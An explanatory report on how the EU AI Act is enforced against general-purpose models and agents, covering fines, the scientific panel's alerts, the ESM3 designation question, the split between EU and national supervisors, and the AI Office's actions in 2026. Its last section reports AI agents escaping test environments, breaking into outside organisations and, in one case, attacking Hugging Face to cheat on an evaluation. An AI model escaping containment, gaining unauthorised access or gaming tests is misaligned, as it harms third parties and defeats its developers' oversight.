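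The current Article 101 sets a single maximum fine for all breaches, so the same limit applies when a provider ignores a request for information or denies access. Christoph gives a lower maximum for those two breaches, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, which would be €200 million for each breach here.

Even after a €600 million fine, the Office would not have tested the model. The Commission also could not order mitigation measures, because it must first evaluate the model and the company refused access. It could instead restrict or withdraw the model, on the ground that nobody outside the company can check whether it is safe. In an urgent case it could order interim measures, though the rules provide for these only before it opens proceedings (3 May in this example).

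The threat of withdrawal may well be more persuasive than the fine. If the model earned the company €2 billion a year in the EU, each year out of that market would cost it more than three times the maximum fine.

### What the Office cannot do

The Office does not approve models before release, although an interim order could stop a particular launch. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the same approach in the rules for AI systems, where providers usually assess their own compliance rather than undergo outside assessment.

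Nobody can force the Commission to use its powers, either. Articles 91 to 93 set out what it "may" do, and the provision on qualified alerts, on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, uses the same word. A downstream provider whose complaint leads to proceedings has the right to comment before the Commission closes them without a decision on a fine. The procedural rules give the complainant no such right if the Commission never opens proceedings.

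A lack of staff could make the Commission selective. Christoph cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission also cannot use physical force. Articles 91 to 93 do not let its staff enter and search a company's offices or seize its servers, and any coercive measure on a country's territory needs the national authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the legal scholar Michiel Luchtman, who writes that coercion "is not a Commission power, but compulsion is". The Commission can compel a provider by fining it for refusing to cooperate.

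Withdrawal has practical limits too. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can cut off European customers within hours. But if anyone can download the model's weights, the company can remove them from its website but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

### Orders to one company and orders to many

A bank supervisor has more control over a single firm than the AI Office does. A bank needs a licence to open in the euro area, and the European Central Bank (ECB) can withdraw it. Under the 2013 regulation that made it a supervisor, the ECB can also inspect a bank's premises, require it to hold more capital, restrict its business, stop it paying dividends and remove unfit managers. It can act on evidence that a bank is likely to break the rules within the next 12 months. Article 93 gives the Commission no comparable power over an AI company's finances or management.

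Financial authorities can also impose a requirement on many banks at once. For example, when lending grows too fast, a national authority can raise the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must hold regardless of how sound each one is.

Requests for information under Article 91 and evaluations under Article 92 concern a particular provider or model. Article 93 refers to "providers" in the plural, but the Commission still needs evidence from an Article 92 evaluation to order mitigation.

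The Commission can, however, send the same questions to 20 providers on the same day and compare the answers. It might learn that most of them rely on the same safety filter or hosting company. This is the closest it can come to examining several providers together. Each question must still serve to check whether the company receiving it complies with the Act, or to help the scientific panel with its work.

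In the purchasing example, the Commission could demand company A's records and test A's model, perhaps in a simulated market with other buying and selling agents. It could ask company C for information to check that C meets the lighter duties for its smaller model, but it could not evaluate that model for systemic risk unless the model entered the top tier. These articles give the Commission no power over start-up B, which provides a system and falls under other parts of the Act. The Commission also could not use them to question company D, whose stock-and-price tool gave the wrong reading.

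## How does a qualified alert from the scientific panel work?

The AI Office depends on providers for most of its evidence, and it chooses which of them to investigate. The scientific panel is a check on both. If its members suspect that a model is dangerous or belongs in the top tier, they can send the Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning under Article 90 of the AI Act. The Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. If it decides not to, the rules on alerts do not require it to explain why.

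### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The regulation allows up to 60 experts, and the European Commission (2025) decided in its call for candidates to appoint that many. Candidates could apply from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

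At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area. Each of these countries gets at least one seat if it has a suitable applicant, and none gets more than three. Going by the countries on the European Commission's list of members, 49 of the 60 meet the nationality condition, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a pioneer of deep learning. Most members work in academia.

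The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Commission makes the formal appointments on the panel's recommendation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives both men these titles in November.

During their two-year term, members cannot work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees of providers can serve, and one member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Members must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

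The panel is less independent of the Commission, which selects its members and can dismiss those who no longer meet the conditions. The AI Office, which the panel is supposed to alert, runs the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The pay rules also favour the Office's priorities, because the Commission pays members only for tasks that the Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently receive only travel expenses.

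### Preparing an alert

Only panel members can decide to prepare an alert, and they can do so at any time without the Commission's permission. An outside researcher or company with evidence would have to persuade members to take it up, or present it at a hearing. The chair can ask the secretariat to organise a hearing if at least three members want one, but the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A hearing would therefore be a poor way to investigate a model whose provider does not yet know that it is under suspicion.

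The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (Article 90(1)(a)) or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk (Article 90(1)(b)).

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but the risk has to be specific. Test results showing that a particular model guided novices through an attack on a power grid would probably be enough, but a general argument that agents are becoming harder to control probably would not, however persuasive. The first ground does not require high-impact capabilities, so it can cover a model outside the top tier.

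Members may need documents that only the provider has. The panel cannot demand them itself, but under Article 91(3) it can ask the Commission to do so. The procedure has several conditions:

1. **A rapporteur makes the request.** The rapporteur is the member in charge of a task. The Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the chair, so members working on their own initiative would first need the Commission to appoint one of them.
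2. **At least a third of the members authorise it.** On a panel of 60, that means 20.
3. **The rapporteur justifies it.** The request must show that the rapporteur could not do the task without the information, and that it asks for no more than the task requires.
4. **The AI Office decides within two weeks.** It assesses whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

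If the Office agrees, the Commission can send the provider a formal request for information. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, can see the answers, and only for a limited time. The Office can refuse them access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

These limits protect trade secrets, but they complicate the panel's vote. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 out of 60, and perhaps three of them have read the provider's documents. The others must rely on what the rapporteur can tell them without breaching confidentiality, and they might reasonably hesitate to accuse a company on that basis.

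Because the required majority is of all members, abstaining normally has the same effect as voting against. The panel can change this by including a "silence procedure" in its rules of procedure, under which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. The regulation does not settle whether the panel could use it for alerts.

The finished alert must name a contact point at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. It can include any other information the panel considers relevant, including evidence the panel has gathered itself. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it there.

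### What the AI Office must do with it

The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. It can ask the panel for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete until the panel replies, so the Office could take much longer than two weeks to decide a difficult case.

The Office must inform the AI Board before it acts, but it does not need the Board's consent. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures.

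If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, and a recital cannot turn that into a duty. The panel can therefore oblige the Office to consider a risk, but not to investigate it.

Article 19 of the implementing regulation, which governs this decision, does not require reasons for closing an alert. This is striking because the same regulation requires reasons for two less important refusals: when the Office rejects the panel's request for information, and when it rejects a national authority's request for the panel's help. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a general duty to give reasons, but that duty is part of each person's right to have their affairs handled fairly, and a court might not regard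 an advisory panel as a person whose affairs the Commission is handling.

The Board might not hear about a closed alert either, since the Office only has to inform it before launching a measure. The public might never learn that the alert existed. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential information, but alerts are not on the list of documents it must publish. An alert could arguably count as an opinion, but the regulation refers to alerts separately elsewhere, and a provider would object to the publication of an unproven suspicion about its model.

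### Designating a model below the compute threshold

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model for the top tier even if its training compute was below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, these individual decisions complement the threshold and should be based on an overall assessment.

Annex XIII sets out what the Commission must take into account. The first criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used for training, which the Commission can also estimate from cost, time or energy. The remaining criteria, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are:

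- the kinds of input and output the model handles, with biological sequences as an example;
- its performance on benchmarks, its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
- its reach in the internal market;
- its number of registered end-users.

The Annex does not weight these criteria or set a passing score. Its only presumption concerns a model's reach and applies at 10,000 registered business users. A popular model enters the top tier only if the Commission also concludes that its overall capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

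Suppose that Company C's open-weight model in the purchasing example took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, well below the threshold, but is unusually good at placing orders and using tools without supervision. If 12,000 European businesses have registered to use it on C's servers, the presumption of reach applies. If the same businesses have downloaded the weights instead, C may have no registered users, and the Commission would have to rely on the model's autonomy and its use of tools. The criteria on users are therefore weakest for open-weight models.

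Designation would also allow an evaluation of C's model for systemic risk. An alert about a model outside the systemic-risk tier might therefore lead to designation and then an evaluation.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, alerts should make the Office aware of models that might need to enter the top tier, which matches the second ground in Article 90. But the only alerts that Article 52(4), in the European Commission's current text, mentions as a basis for designation are those on the first ground, a concrete risk. Article 51, on ai-act-law.eu, mentions qualified alerts without distinguishing between the grounds. The mismatch should rarely matter, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, but a careful panel would still cite both grounds whenever the facts allowed.

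### ESM3 as a test case

Only a model that already counts as general-purpose can be designated. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that this condition could exclude some models with dangerous abilities in a single field. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user enters what they know about a protein, such as part of its amino acid chain or keywords for its function, and the model predicts the rest. This can speed up the design of vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone design a pathogen that evades them.

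Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and conclude that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They base this on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments, and acknowledge that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. They also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. The evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is therefore thin, but the panel would only need reason to suspect a concrete risk. It has members who could judge the matter, including Cassidy Nelson, who helped develop the method of analysis that the paper uses.

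An alert would face a legal obstacle before anyone weighed that evidence, because both grounds in Article 90 apply only to general-purpose models. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" but does not specify whether many tasks within biology are enough. The recitals support either reading. One suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Another gives text, audio, images and video as examples of flexible content, which suggests that the legislators were thinking of models like chatbots.

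The Commission's guidelines lean towards excluding models like ESM3, which produces proteins and does not converse in human language. Their rough test is mainly whether a model generates language, on the ground that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 fails this test. The guidelines' examples of models outside the definition include those trained specifically to model physical systems.

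They also point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, and take this as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind. That is plausible, but the Annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The phrase would still make sense for a language model that can also read and write DNA, so it does not show that a model restricted to biology should count as general-purpose.

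The guidelines' test also requires more than 10^23 training operations, and the paper appears to give the wrong figure for the smallest version of ESM3. It says that version used 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train on 771 billion tokens (units of data). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, which gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size. The model would have had to go through its data more than 15 times to reach 10^23. The paper's figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

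Anyone can download the small version, while the company offers the larger ones only through an interface with safety filters. If the rule of thumb is roughly right, dropping the language requirement would help to bring the filtered model into scope but leave the freely available one below the guidelines' threshold.

Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy. The Commission would have to read "generality" more broadly and then use Article 51. It could do this despite its guidelines, which are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, though only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer to combine designation with revised guidelines, perhaps to test whether a model performs a wide range of tasks within a specialised field. They also consider amending the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous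 models whether or not they are general-purpose, which would be more robust but slower. Changing Annex XIII alone would not help, because the obstacle is the definition of a general-purpose model.

An alert may not be the panel's best way to raise such a case. Article 68 also tasks the panel with advising the Office on how to classify models, so it could issue an opinion that the guidelines define generality too narrowly. It would not have to prove that ESM3 is dangerous, and the secretariat would normally have to publish the opinion.

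### Compared with the European Systemic Risk Board

Financial supervision has an older warning system that puts more pressure on its recipients. After the 2008 crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) through Regulation 1092/2010 to monitor the stability of the whole financial system. The ESRB can issue a warning about a significant risk, or a recommendation that asks for specific action within a set time. It cannot compel anyone to act, but recipients of a recommendation must report what they have done and justify any inaction.

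| | Qualified alert | ESRB recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Independent experts | Mainly central bankers and heads of financial authorities |
| Majority | More than half of all members | Two-thirds of the votes cast |
| Subject | A general-purpose model | A significant risk to financial stability |
| Recipient | The AI Office | For example, a member state, a supervisor or the EU as a whole |
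| Time to respond | Two weeks from a complete alert | Set in each recommendation |
| If the recipient does nothing | The Office closes the alert, with no express duty to give reasons | The recipient must justify its inaction |
| Publication | No express rule | Decided case by case, by two-thirds of the votes cast |

The ESRB's work on housing shows how this pressure can build. In 2016 it warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets, such as high household debt. Three years later it judged that six of them had not done enough and sent them recommendations. The duty to explain applies only to recommendations, so governments don't have to answer warnings. If the ESRB considers an answer to a recommendation inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the Council, where politicians can ask the government or authority concerned to defend itself.

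The scientific panel has no such audience. If the Office closed an alert about a model that later caused a disaster, outsiders might not be able to find out whether it had weighed the evidence carefully or lacked the staff to do so. A duty to give written reasons would make the Office more careful, and the panel too, since the reasons would also reveal a weak alert.

The alert is better suited to an emergency because it goes directly to an authority that can question the provider, test the model and restrict it, whereas the ESRB usually has to persuade somebody else to act. Two weeks is also quick compared with ESRB recommendations, which often allow months or years. Confidentiality also has advantages, because a public alert that described a model's dangerous ability in detail could help people misuse it, and a mistaken one could seriously harm a company.

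The Office's discretion also lets a small staff concentrate on the most serious cases. An act-or-explain rule would take up some of its time, and recipients can satisfy such a rule with empty explanations. Still, writing a short reason seems a small burden compared with the harm that could follow from ignoring a warning. The Office could send the reason to the panel and the AI Board without publishing it, removing business secrets for members who are not entitled to see them. The Commission could introduce this rule by amending its implementing regulation, without changing the AI Act.

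Many of the ESRB's members lead the authorities that receive its recommendations, so they know the system from the inside but may be reluctant to criticise one another. The panel's scientists have no agency of their own to defend, so they can be more candid about a model, but they have less information and can rely only on the quality of their argument to persuade.

### Alerts so far

As of 5 December 2026, neither the panel nor the Commission had announced a qualified alert. Since the rules do not clearly require publication, the panel could have sent one in confidence.

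Public information suggests that the panel has worked mainly by cooperating with the Office. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of their models, and afterwards contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its members first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They discussed the panel's initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Office also invited them to propose their own topics.

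Working this way is quicker than collecting 31 votes, and it lets the panel influence an investigation before it has enough evidence for an alert. But the Office decides whether to invite the panel's questions and which of them to use. The panel would need the formal alert most if its members saw a danger that the Office did not want to investigate.

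## Who supervises an agent when its model and product come from different companies?

The scientific panel's alerts concern models, but people buy and use agents, which the AI Act treats as AI systems. The AI Office supervises every general-purpose model, and it usually supervises an agent too if the same company made the agent and the model. If a start-up built the agent on another company's model, a national market surveillance authority normally supervises the agent.

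### Which agents the AI Office supervises

The amended text of Article 75, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two kinds of AI system. The new rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

**Same-company systems** run on a general-purpose model from the system's own provider or from another company in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group). An agent that OpenAI builds on its own model is an example. If a model company buys a start-up whose agent runs on its model, the Office takes over supervision of the agent, even if the agent's code stays the same.

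**Systems in very large platforms and search engines** are those that constitute, or form part of, a service the Commission has designated under the DSA. The category includes them regardless of who made the model, and even if they do not use a general-purpose model.

Article 75 leaves four groups of same-company systems with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys;
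- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
- systems for the administration of justice.

The reference to Article 74(6) is puzzling because that paragraph only concerns financial institutions. If the reference is read literally, the exception for police and border authorities would cover almost nothing. In *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS applies the reference to financial institutions alone, which makes better sense of the text.

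As Article 75 is worded, none of the four exceptions applies to systems inside designated platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, supervises the systems those institutions use, which are outside the Office's remit.

The Office's competence covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. In the purchasing example, the retailer would therefore remain under a national authority even if it bought its agent directly from company A. The Office would check how A built the agent, and the national authority would check how the retailer used it.

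### Stronger powers over products than over models

Article 75a lets the Office inspect companies whose systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files during the inspection. If national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must apply for it. The judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

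The Office can also order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep relevant data. Under Article 75c, it can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover to make a company cooperate. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

A company that sells both a model and an agent is more exposed to enforcement than one that sells only the model, because the Office has neither a right of entry nor a clear power to impose daily penalties when it investigates a model. The Office can use what it finds in an inspection for the purposes of the Act, which presumably include enforcing the rules on models. But it must state the subject of an inspection, so a company could object to a product inspection that was really a search for evidence about its model.

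### National authorities

Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, one of which must act as the country's single point of contact (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Germany's single point of contact is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, whose *Single Point of Contact* describes the role as a link between the AI Office and the member states' authorities.

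Article 74 divides the work further by sector. The authority that supervises medical devices normally also supervises high-risk AI in them. Financial supervisors cover the high-risk systems that banks use to provide financial services. Data protection authorities, or similarly independent bodies, cover many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland has spread the work over about 15 authorities.

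This arrangement works better for a tool with one purpose than for an agent with many. If a bank uses the same agent to assess loans and screen job applicants, the financial supervisor is responsible for the loans, and another authority may be responsible for the hiring.

The Act also does not appoint a lead authority for an agent sold in several countries, unlike EU data protection law, which does so for companies that operate across borders. Any national authority can investigate an agent on its own market. If the provider does not correct a breach, the authority can restrict the agent there and notify the other authorities. If nobody objects within three months, the other countries must take restrictive measures too. If another authority or the Commission objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. For banned practices, these periods are 30 and 60 days.

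Many countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for setting up their authorities. In March 2026, the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 single points of contact, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By 17 June, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify products. Another 12 had taken some steps, and six had designated neither.

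The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a figure that is hard to reconcile with these counts and may include authorities that supervise other products. Going by the counts, a start-up's agent could have had a supervisor in one country and none in the next. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page, the Commission can open an infringement procedure against a country that misses the deadline.

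### Four agents and their supervisors

The table covers cases where none of the four exceptions applies. It leaves out deployers, which remain under national supervision unless they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

| Agent | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the product | How authorities get help or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's agent on its own model | AI Office | AI Office | A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months |
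| A start-up's agent on another company's model | AI Office | National authority | If the agent is high-risk, the authority can ask the Office for information about the model and get an answer within 30 days; it can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model provider, with no deadline |
| A start-up's agent that switches between three other companies' models | AI Office, for all three | National authority | The same routes, possibly with a request about each model |
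| An agent inside a designated search engine | AI Office, if it is a general-purpose model | AI Office | The Commission's DSA staff can ask for the Office's opinion; national authorities can ask the Office to act |

When a national authority asks the Office to act on a company's own agent, it must name the company and give well-founded reasons for suspecting it. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and explain any decision not to act, which the rules on qualified alerts do not require.

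The Office can in turn ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf. It must notify the authority before restricting an agent on that country's market.

An authority may use the 30-day procedure in Article 75(3) when it cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model. It must first have made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself, and the AI Office decides which information is relevant.

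This procedure covers only high-risk systems, so it is probably of little use before the delayed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Even then, an agent that only sells goods to shops would not normally count as high-risk. In the purchasing example, an authority investigating start-up B's selling agent would have to ask the Commission to use its powers over company C, and could not require an answer by a particular date.

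Article 75(2) gives the Office a larger role in supervising general-purpose agents. If customers can use such an agent directly for at least one high-risk purpose, and an authority has sufficient reason to think the agent breaks the rules, the authority must cooperate with the Office to evaluate it. This might cover an AI assistant for office work that can also rank job applicants.

If a start-up's agent switches between three models, an investigator would first have to find out which one was running when something went wrong. The start-up's logs might record this, but the AI Office's files on the models would not.

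It is less clear who supervises the agent if one of the three model companies also made it. Article 75 does not specify whether all the models in a system must come from its provider, or whether one is enough. If all must, a company could move its agent out of the Office's exclusive competence by adding a rival's model. Requiring only one would prevent this, and seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

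A recital of the Digital Omnibus makes the risk assessments, safeguards and audits under the DSA the "first point of entry" for assessing an agent in a search engine. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

The same recital allows officials to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A search company could therefore stop the Office from using a document against it that the Commission already has under the DSA. The Office would then have to request the information again under the AI Act.

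### The AI Board

The AI Board brings together member states and EU bodies. Under Article 65, each member state sends one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes part as an observer. The AI Office provides the secretariat and attends meetings but cannot vote. One of the Board's standing groups is a forum for market surveillance authorities, where an authority in Spain could learn that one in Finland had received complaints about the same agent.

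Article 66 makes the Board an adviser. It can issue opinions and recommendations without a request from the Commission, including on how AI value chains are changing and what this means for accountability. It could therefore take up the problem of agents that combine several companies' models.

The Board gets notice before the Office acts on a qualified alert and is consulted before an evaluation. It can also give the Commission an opinion on the alert and receive the views of member states, but the Act does not require the Office to wait for that opinion. The Office has two weeks to decide on a complete alert, while the European Commission lists four Board meetings in 2026, two to three months apart. To give an opinion in time, the Board would usually have to respond in writing or hold an extra meeting.

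The Board cannot open an investigation, demand documents, fine a company or veto a measure. It can support joint investigations by national authorities only if those authorities agree. If they disagree about restricting an agent, the Commission decides. The European Data Protection Board, by contrast, can resolve some disputes between privacy regulators with binding decisions.

On 18 November 2026, the Board endorsed new rules of procedure under which it will elect its chair for two years. Ireland chaired that meeting as holder of the EU Council presidency, which passes to another country every six months. The new rules will first apply at a meeting expected in early March 2027, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). A chair elected for two years could follow a long investigation from start to finish, but would have no more power over it than earlier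 chairs had.

### The Advisory Forum

Under Article 67, the Advisory Forum gives the Board and the Commission the views of industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the three European standards organisations have permanent seats on it, which could be useful for agents because common standards might let companies identify one another's agents and keep comparable records.

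The AI Office presented possible subjects for advice at the AI Act Advisory Forum's second meeting, on 16 November. Members discussed either AI agents or AI companions in small groups, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Commission did not announce which subject the Forum would take up. Advice on agents would not bind the Office, and the Forum has no power to collect evidence from companies.

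### Speed and closeness to the user

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division of responsibilities between national authorities and the AI Office, and could delay intervention. In the purchasing example, suppose company A also built the retailer's agent. The Office would supervise that agent and the models from A and C, while a national authority would supervise start-up B's selling agent. Other authorities would be responsible for retailers and wholesalers in their own countries. To understand why the agents kept cancelling and reordering, somebody would have to compare both sides' records, and no authority would have all of them.

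A single supervisor could not have stopped hundreds of agents that reacted at once. The delay would matter more afterwards, because the agents could repeat the mistake while the authorities were still exchanging requests.

There are good reasons to keep national authorities involved, however. A hospital can complain to them in its own language, and a medical regulator knows better than an official in Brussels what a late delivery does to patients. A local inspector can also visit the places where agents are used. The Office could not watch every business that uses an agent, and making it supervise every start-up's product as well might replace delays between authorities with a backlog at the Office.

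Few authorities have staff who understand agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Brussels and the member states are competing for the same scarce specialists. They put base pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. One well-staffed team could at least keep 27 countries from all trying to hire the same experts.

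National authorities are closer to users, which is a convincing reason for them to supervise an agent that does one job in one sector. This reason is weaker for a general agent sold across Europe, because each authority might see only a few odd failures and miss the pattern. Closeness to users also doesn't explain how Article 75 divides supervision, which depends mostly on who owns the model. A hospital that uses OpenAI's own agent is just as close to its national authority as one that uses a start-up's agent on the same model.

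Banking supervision in the euro area is more flexible. The European Central Bank supervises the most important banks directly and leaves smaller ones to national authorities, but it can take over the supervision of a smaller bank when consistency requires it. The AI Office cannot take over the supervision of start-up B, even if B's agent causes trouble in ten countries. Article 74(11) allows the Commission and national authorities to propose joint investigations, which the Office would coordinate, but only for categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two countries.

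Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that authorities already collect under the Act, perhaps in the AI Office. This would be a smaller change than moving powers to Brussels, and would let national authorities keep their local knowledge. Pooling would help most if authorities recorded which models and tools each agent used, so that the Office could notice when failures in several countries had something in common.

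## How has the AI Office used its powers since August 2026?

Between 2 August and early December 2026, the AI Office used only one of its formal powers, the request for information. It questioned more than 30 model providers in August. In the autumn it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during the summer. The Commission has not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine. It may open formal proceedings against the two companies in December or January, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its maker is still testing it.

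### The break-ins of July 2026

In July, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where developers store and share models and data, in an attempt to cheat on an evaluation of its abilities. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's production systems, the computers that serve its customers. One of the two models the agent ran on was Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship.

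Anthropic disclosed a similar case. One of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The Commission could not yet compel OpenAI or Anthropic to answer questions. Foo reported on 31 July that it was talking to both companies, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By then, OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The notification would make it slightly awkward for OpenAI to argue that the Act does not apply, but it does not prove that OpenAI thinks the Act applies, because a company can notify a regulator as a precaution.

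### The first requests, 24 August

The AI Office sent its first "simple" requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to fine companies for ignoring them.

The Commission has not published a list of the providers that received its information requests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, puts the number at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later said the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

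They covered three topics, which Virkkunen set out in October and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports:

- security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of;
- external evaluation;
- how companies monitor the use of their models.

The Office also asked about copyright. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He found the Office very cooperative before August. He thinks it now expects providers to have finished preparing, which includes checking whether their models pose systemic risk, drafting the documentation, and either signing the Code of Practice or finding another way to comply.

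If more than 30 companies received requests, many probably got only the general questions, because the Code's drafters expected at most 15 companies to have models with systemic risk.

The Office can now compare the providers' answers. But the topics Virkkunen named all concern each company's own practices, so a provider could answer fully without mentioning tools or suppliers it shares with competitors.

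### More incidents

OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, two days after the requests went out. Huxiu contrasts the report with the findings of security experts, who concluded that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue. If the experts are right, the Commission would have a stronger case that OpenAI handled a known risk badly. Huxiu also mentions that Meta's model Muse Spark got into outside systems during an evaluation, but accounts of the later requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

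Another case followed in September, when the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). "We have seen many losses of control recently," said the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier. Having a German victim helps the Commission legally, because nobody can argue that the incident happened entirely outside the EU.

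### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies had given the Office documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Office considered these documents insufficient and had sent formal requests. German media had reported on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information from the two companies about the attacks.

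On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) and monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing). The experts told her that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. They also warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which is based on Euronews.

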